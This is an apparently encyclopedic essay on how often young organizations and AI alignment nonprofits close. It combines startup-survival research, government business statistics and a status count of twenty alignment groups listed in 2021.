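Evidence that one nonprofit's published failure changed another's plans is much harder to find. Redwood's critics remarked that researchers generally switched their focus to large language models after MIRI announced its failure. But OpenAI had released GPT-3 earlier that year, which gave researchers a strong reason to switch regardless of what MIRI did. MIRI had published no technical results for other researchers to learn from, and its leaders said that their failure had not made them more hopeful about other groups' approaches.

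Soon after Redwood reported its failure, one reader gave GPT-3 the passage about the man whose eyes explode. GPT-3 missed the injury when asked directly but found it when told to go through the text step by step. Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, because its attacker had tailored the passage to fool a different model, and that the important question was how easily someone could find a new passage that fooled GPT-3.

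When LTFF closed, it treated waiting applicants much as Hepburn had asked, but there is no evidence that Hepburn's experience prompted this. A researcher who reads a retrospective and drops a similar plan leaves no record, so published failures may have more influence than anyone can document. When groups announce a project, they could make that influence visible by naming the earlier failures they considered and saying what they intend to do differently.

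## How often young nonprofits and startups close, and how alignment organizations compare

Published accounts of failure explain why particular groups closed, but they can't show how often alignment nonprofits close, because many people who close an organization never write about it. Researchers have studied the survival of other young organizations since the 1960s. They mostly agree that organizations are most likely to close in their early years, but disagree about which of those years are riskiest.

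### New, adolescent and small organizations

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe proposed "as a general rule" that new organizations fail at a higher rate than old ones, which he called the liability of newness. According to *New Venture Survival*, a review of later research, the idea implies that an organization's risk of failure falls steadily as it ages, regardless of its type or where and when it started.

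Stinchcombe's reasons concerned people as much as money. People in a new organization have to learn unfamiliar jobs, work with strangers and find resources quickly. They have no established routines for who decides what or which work is rewarded. Nonprofit Quarterly applies the same reasoning to new charities. The Center for AI Policy, with its inexperienced first team and overloaded director, had several of these problems at once.

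Some later researchers found instead that the risk of closure starts low, rises and then falls, a pattern they called the liability of adolescence. Founders begin with savings, a grant or other people's goodwill, and their supporters wait a while before judging them. This early protection ends when the initial resources run out. The pattern would fit an alignment group that starts on a one-year grant, since it is unlikely to run out of money in its first few months but may do so soon after the grant ends.

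The two patterns can produce the same number of survivors. The table follows 100 invented organizations in each case.

| Year | Newness: closures among those still open | Newness: survivors | Adolescence: closures among those still open | Adolescence: survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80 | 3% | 97 |
| 2 | 12% | 70 | 20% | 78 |
| 3 | 8% | 65 | 12% | 68 |
| 4 | 5% | 62 | 8% | 63 |
| 5 | 3% | 60 | 5% | 60 |

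Both cases have the same five yearly risks in a different order, so 60 organizations survive either way, and counting survivors after five years wouldn't show which pattern had occurred. But the order affects how a donor can best help. If newness is the main danger, a group most needs help with hiring and management as soon as it starts. If the main danger comes when a honeymoon period ends, the donor can do more good by deciding early about a second grant.

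Small organizations may also fail more often than large ones of the same age, which researchers call the liability of smallness. When one person leaves a group of eight, the group may lose the only person who understands its accounts. Most new organizations are small, so the effects of newness and smallness are easy to confuse. In a review of earlier research, Singh (1990) treated them as separate explanations. Another explanation was that conditions at an organization's founding affect its chances of survival long afterward.

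### Following startups from the first idea

Yang and Aldrich (2017) argued in *“The liability of newness” revisited* that researchers had disagreed about the first months because most had started counting too late. Earlier studies usually took their samples from official registers, which left out founders who gave up before registering a business, even though Stinchcombe had been most concerned with that early struggle.

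Yang and Aldrich studied 1,030 ventures from a survey that screened almost 32,000 American adults in 2005 to find people who were starting a business. Interviewers returned to the founders every year until 2011. The study counted each venture's age from the month its founder began working on it. When founders said they had given up, the interviewers asked whether anyone else was continuing the venture. Only 8 percent said yes, so a founder's departure nearly always ended it.

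About half the ventures ended during the six years. The monthly hazard rate, the share of surviving ventures that close during a month, was 3.1 percent at the beginning and 1.5 percent by the 40th month. Over a whole year, the first rate would close nearly a third of ventures and the second about a sixth. The rate fell from the start, whereas an earlier study of businesses registered in Munich had found an initial period of few closures before the monthly rate peaked at 1.8 percent.

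Even this survey missed some early failures, because it could not include ventures that ended before it began. Its sample therefore contains too many ventures that were likely to survive. Yang and Aldrich adjusted for this by counting each venture as at risk of ending only from the month it entered the survey. If a venture was ten months old at its first interview, for example, they did not treat those ten months as evidence that young ventures survive.

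Yang and Aldrich also found that what founders did later mattered more than their initial advantages, only a few of which lowered the risk of closure. Raising additional money, establishing routines and becoming visible to outsiders, for example by registering with the government, all helped. On average, ventures received about $33,000 in their first year and $62,000 afterward. The results held when Yang and Aldrich accounted for whether a venture had revenue and whether its revenue exceeded its expenses.

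This doesn't prove that hiring an accountant can save a struggling venture, because founders may hire accountants and invest more when they can already see that things are going well, perhaps before any revenue arrives. The finding about the first months is firmer, and it suggests that any list of alignment charities omits the riskiest period. For example, two researchers who spend four months on an idea and then take jobs may never incorporate or appear on any list.

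### Official business figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 34.7 percent of the American private-sector establishments started in March 2013 were still operating ten years later. The survival rate fell by 20.4 percentage points in the first year, more than in any later year. Every large industry group also had its largest drop in the first year, and construction fell the most, by 24 points.

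Of every 1,000 establishments, 796 survived the first year and 347 survived all ten. The closure rate was therefore about 20 percent in the first year and averaged about 9 percent a year after that. A constant rate of 10 percent a year would leave almost the same number after ten years, 349, but would be misleading because it would greatly understate closures in the first year.

Mining, quarrying, and oil and gas extraction had another bad year between 2015 and 2016, when the industry's survival rate dropped by 15.3 points after oil prices collapsed. The rate stayed below those of other industries. These establishments were more than two years old, so the liability of newness should have been easing. A shock that hits a whole industry can close organizations of any age, and for alignment nonprofits the closest equivalent would be the loss of a large funder.

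Grimoldby (2026) explains in *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* that an establishment is usually a single physical location with one main activity, and that a firm may own several. The closure figures therefore include shops shut by chains that stay in business. They also include profitable businesses that closed because their owners retired, so they don't measure failure alone.

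The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *New business establishments* (2005), an older analysis, avoided the problem of chains by including only new firms that opened a single establishment. It also tested the common belief that restaurants fail unusually often. In leisure and hospitality, the sector that includes them, 65 percent of new firms survived two years and 44 percent survived four, only slightly below average. At those rates, almost a fifth of the surviving firms closed each year, so a high closure rate can be normal.

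### Evidence from other nonprofits

A charity depends on whether outsiders think it deserves support, whereas a restaurant soon runs out of money if it loses customers. *Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness* compared two explanations for the high death rate of young organizations among voluntary social service organizations: a lack of acceptance by outsiders and poor internal coordination.

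The evidence favored outside acceptance, since organizations closed less often if they had a listing in a community directory, a charitable registration number or a larger board when founded. These signs may not themselves protect an organization. Well-connected founders can recruit more directors and complete the paperwork sooner, and their organizations might have survived without either.

In AI safety, a grant from a respected funder is probably stronger evidence to outsiders that a group deserves support than a registration number is. The private donor who hesitated over AI Safety Support had taken the Long-Term Future Fund's silence as a bad sign. One funder's decision can therefore change a group's chances with several others.

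In Minneapolis and St. Paul, researchers compared their model of why nonprofits close with the accounts of former executives and board members of 31 nonprofits that had closed between 1980 and 1994. Interviews can reveal quarrels and exhaustion that don't appear in tax returns. But a sample of only closed nonprofits can't show which problems make closure more likely. If most of the 31 had lost a major donor, a researcher would still need to know how many surviving nonprofits had lost one too.

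### Does a pivot make closure more likely?

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that an established organization may endanger itself by changing, even when the change is a good idea. It has to replace routines that worked with new ones, so it loses some of the protection that comes with age.

Hannan, Polos and Carroll (2002), in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I*, developed this into a theory of cascades, in which one change makes others necessary and the organization spends time and misses opportunities while it carries them out. The theory predicts that a change raises the risk of death more if it sets off a larger cascade, and that the risk grows the longer the reorganization lasts. Hannan and colleagues derived these predictions from assumptions about how organizations work, so the predictions still need testing against real organizations.

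MIRI's move from research to policy is an example of a cascade. Once it decided to address governments and the public, it needed people who could write for them, a team that understood treaties, a different kind of chief executive and donors who liked the new plan. It had already spent two years looking for a research program to replace the one that failed. On this theory, MIRI should have been in danger of closing for much of that time.

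The evidence that organizational changes raise the risk of closure is mixed. Among the voluntary social service organizations, most internal changes were unrelated to closure. *Resetting the Clock* (1993) found that the effect of change on the risk of failure depended on the type of change and varied over time. Its title refers to the idea that a reorganized group becomes new again in some respects. If so, the added risk should fade as people settle into new routines.

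A temporary increase in the risk of closing can be worth accepting. Suppose a group has a 10 percent chance of closing each year if it keeps its old program, perhaps because funders are losing interest. If it pivots, the annual chance rises to 15 percent for two years, then falls to 5 percent.

| Years after the decision | Chance of surviving without a pivot | Chance of surviving with a pivot |
|---|---|---|
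| 1 | 90% | 85% |
| 2 | 81% | 72% |
| 3 | 73% | 69% |
| 4 | 66% | 65% |
| 5 | 59% | 62% |

In this invented case, the pivot leaves the group worse off for four years and better off in the fifth. If the reorganization took three years instead of two, the group would still be worse off after five years, with a 55 percent chance of surviving. This is a reason to finish a pivot quickly, though a board can't always do so because finding a better research program may take a long time.

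MIRI and Redwood both survived their pivots, but both were unusually well funded. MIRI had reserves and Redwood had a very large funder, whereas Arkose was nearly out of money when it decided against a redesign. Groups with little money may close before they can pivot, so the survival of those that do pivot makes changing direction look safer than it is.

### What a yearly risk means for 20 organizations

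Even a small yearly closure rate adds up over time. If 5 percent of the remaining organizations close each year, 77 percent (0.95^5) are left after five years, so a group of 20 would lose four or five. At 10 percent a year, 59 percent are left and the group would lose about eight.

These are averages, and a group of only 20 organizations could differ from them by chance. The next table includes the chance of seeing only a few closures in five years, assuming that organizations close independently of one another.

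| Yearly hazard rate | Survive five years | Expected closures among 20 | Chance of two or fewer closures | Chance of three or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 1.9 | 70% | 88% |
| 5% | 77% | 4.5 | 14% | 31% |
| 10% | 59% | 8.2 | 0.3% | 1.3% |

### A count of the organizations working in 2021

To estimate a closure rate, a researcher needs a list of organizations made before anyone knew which would close. A list built from well-known closures would contain too many failures, and a list of organizations that still exist would contain none. The Bureau of Labor Statistics avoids this problem by tracking the same establishments over time.

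A suitable list of AI safety organizations comes from a reviewer's annual comparison, written to help donors choose among them. The December 2021 edition had sections on 31 organizations. Three were the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and eight were funders or groups that supported other people's work. The remaining 20 were mostly research groups, with a few that trained researchers or ran shared services.

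The following count, compiled for this reference, gives the status of those 20 organizations in October 2026, almost five years later. An organization counts as active unless there is public evidence that it closed, became dormant, converted into a company or replaced its main line of work.

| Status | Number | Organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Active in broadly the same work | 15 | AI Impacts; AI Safety Camp; Alignment Research Center; Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI); Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Center on Long-Term Risk; Centre for Long-Term Resilience; Centre for the Study of Existential Risk; Convergence Analysis; Future of Life Institute; Global Catastrophic Risk Institute; GovAI; Lightcone Infrastructure; Rethink Priorities; Stanford Existential Risks Initiative |
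| Pivoted | 2 | MIRI; Redwood Research |
| Converted, with the original charity nearly dormant | 1 | Ought |
| Closed | 2 | Future of Humanity Institute (2024); Global Priorities Institute (2025) |

Two closures in 20 is 10 percent over five years, or about 2 percent a year. Because the sample is small, this count is compatible with a true five-year risk of anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent. The upper end is the risk at which two or fewer closures would have only a 2.5 percent chance of occurring, and the lower end is the risk at which two or more would have that same chance.

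More closures would not have made the estimate much more precise. Four closures in 20, for example, would be compatible with a risk of about 6 to 44 percent.

The count is still evidence against a high closure rate. If the groups had closed at 10 percent a year, which roughly matches the government's ten-year figure for businesses, the chance of two or fewer closures would have been 3 in 1,000. The established alignment groups of 2021 probably closed less often than new American businesses do, which is not very surprising because many of them were no longer new.

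### Counting the dormant

The closure rate depends on how Ought is classified. A startup investor would call it a success because its product continues at Elicit, but the charity is nearly dormant. For a donor asking how many research nonprofits had stopped doing research, Ought would count as a closure. That makes three closures among 20 organizations, or 15 percent, with a range of 3 to 38 percent.

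Other organizations may have stopped work without announcing it. AI Impacts, Convergence Analysis, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative are the most likely to be wrongly listed as active, because they are small or rely heavily on part-time staff and students. If all four were dormant, seven of the 20 organizations, or 35 percent, would have stopped. A yearly rate of 10 percent would produce eight, so the apparent advantage over businesses would disappear.

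A snapshot can also make a temporary lull look permanent. AI Impacts had only one or two people for most of 2021 and planned to hire again the following year. Redwood later shrank to two researchers before growing again. Elizabeth Searing, who studies nonprofit finances, has argued that nonprofits don't divide well into living and dead, since some linger and others come back.

The Future of Humanity Institute, by contrast, was still one of the main research groups in the 2021 review but had lost many of its researchers by the time it formally closed. Someone measuring lost research rather than closed institutions might date its end two or three years earlier.

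Adding the eight funders and support groups brings the total to four closures in 28, or 14 percent, with a range of 4 to 33 percent. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, and the FTX Foundation, which the review described as about to launch, collapsed within a year. AI Safety Support's own program also stopped, although its charity survived. Counting AI Safety Support and Ought as dormant raises the total to six in 28, or 21 percent, with a range of 8 to 41 percent.

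### Who was missing from the list

The 2021 list includes only organizations that survived long enough for the reviewer to notice them, a weakness that Yang and Aldrich tried to correct in their survey. MIRI was 21 years old by then and the Future of Humanity Institute was 16, so neither can show how often organizations close in their first year.

Arkose and the Center for AI Policy, which both closed in 2025, aren't on the list because they started in 2023. They come to mind because they closed, so adding them now would bias the count. A fair test of young groups would require a list of every alignment nonprofit that started in 2023, including those unknown to outsiders.

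Four organizations on the list began in their current form in 2021: the Alignment Research Center, GovAI, Lightcone and Redwood. All four were operating in 2026, while the two that closed were older. Four organizations are far too few to test the liability of newness, which this pattern seems to contradict. Even if the true risk of closing within five years were 60 percent, all four would survive about once in 40 tries. They were also unusual newcomers. GovAI began as a team at an established institute, Lightcone ran a website that already had many readers, and the founders of the other two were well known to funders.

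The count shows no liability of smallness either. Convergence Analysis spent about $10,000 in 2021, and AI Safety Camp about $30,000. An organization this small has few salaries to pay, and volunteers can keep it going through a bad year. Groups may be most at risk a little later, when they have hired enough people to need a steady income but have only one or two funders.

### Could donors have seen the closures coming?

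Two economists, Howard Tuckman and Cyril Chang, proposed four financial warning signs for nonprofits in 1991:

1. The organization has little equity (what it owns minus what it owes) compared with its income.
2. It depends on few sources of income.
3. It spends little on administration, so it has no overhead to cut before it has to cut its programs.
4. It has little or no surplus at the end of the year.

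They considered a nonprofit at risk if it was in the worst fifth on any one of these measures, and at severe risk if it was in the worst fifth on all four. Later researchers tested the measures and found that they helped predict closure for some kinds of arts organizations but not others.

Most alignment nonprofits would show some of these warning signs because they depend on donations from a few funders, so those signs are of little use for predicting which will close. MIRI would also have failed the surplus test in 2024, but it was deliberately living on its reserves and had enough equity to do so.

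The 2021 reviewer estimated runway for many of the organizations by dividing their cash and pledged funding by the next year's planned budget. CHAI had about six years, MIRI about five years, AI Safety Support eight months and AI Impacts six months. AI Safety Support's program stopped in 2023, while AI Impacts stayed open, so a short runway was at best a weak predictor of closure.

One problem with the calculation is that it assumes a group will spend as much as it hopes to. The table compares the result with how long the same money would have lasted if spending had stayed at its 2021 level.

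| Organization | Cash and pledges | 2021 spending | 2022 plan | Runway at planned spending | Runway at 2021 spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | $340,000 | $240,000 | $650,000 | 6 months | 17 months |
| AI Safety Camp | $236,000 | $29,665 | $153,400 | 18 months | 8 years |
| AI Safety Support | $440,000 | $170,000 | $650,000 | 8 months | 31 months |

All three wanted to grow quickly. A group planning to do so can choose how much financial risk to take, at least until it has hired people. AI Safety Support planned to almost quadruple its spending, assuming more funding would come, and eight months of runway is little more than the time SFF takes to decide on a grant. The figures don't include its actual spending in 2022, so we can't tell whether slower growth would have saved it.

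Runway would not have helped anyone predict the two closures among the 20 organizations. The Global Priorities Institute told the reviewer that runway wasn't really meaningful for it, because Oxford required it to have several years of funding in place for each employee. The Future of Humanity Institute couldn't share its finances because of the university's ban on fundraising, but it apparently had enough money to last until the ban was due to end.

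### University institutes die differently

Both institutes belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Six of the 20 organizations were part of a university in 2021, and two of those six closed, compared with none of the other 14. If two of the 20 had closed at random, there would have been about an 8 percent chance that both were university groups. That is suggestive, but such patterns are easy to find after looking at the results, and two closures in one faculty may not be independent evidence.

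University institutes probably face different risks. An institute can't go bankrupt on its own, and the university provides a payroll, a building and a respected name, which should protect a new group from some of the problems Stinchcombe described. But the institute depends on its department's support, as the Future of Humanity Institute found.

The Future of Humanity Institute resembled one location of a much larger firm. Its closure would appear in a count of establishments but not in a count of firms, because Oxford still exists. Some of the other groups on the list were not independent either. AI Impacts was a project of MIRI, and AI Safety Camp was part of AI Safety Support. The camp continued after its parent's own program stopped, so an organization's work can end before or after the organization does.

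### Twenty organizations that share a funder

The ranges above assume that organizations close independently of one another, which is doubtful in a field where one funder has supplied most of the money.

If 20 organizations with separate donors each had a 5 percent chance of closing every year, about one would close each year on average, and the chance that none closed in five years would be only 0.6 percent. If all 20 relied on the same donor, who had a 5 percent chance each year of withdrawing and closing them all, each organization would face the same risk. But the chance that none closed in five years would be 77 percent, because all 20 would survive as long as that donor stayed.

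Five years without a closure would therefore be strong evidence of safety for organizations with separate donors, but very weak evidence for organizations that shared one. The alignment groups of 2021 were somewhere in between. CHAI and MIRI had years of reserves, the university institutes had some protection from their hosts, and several groups had support from SFF. But if Open Philanthropy had left the field, many of them would have been hurt in the same year.

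One large funder, FTX, collapsed during the period, and none of the 20 organizations is known to have closed because of it. That is mildly reassuring, though FTX had been giving for less than a year. Open Philanthropy kept funding AI safety throughout, so the count doesn't show how many groups could survive without its funding.
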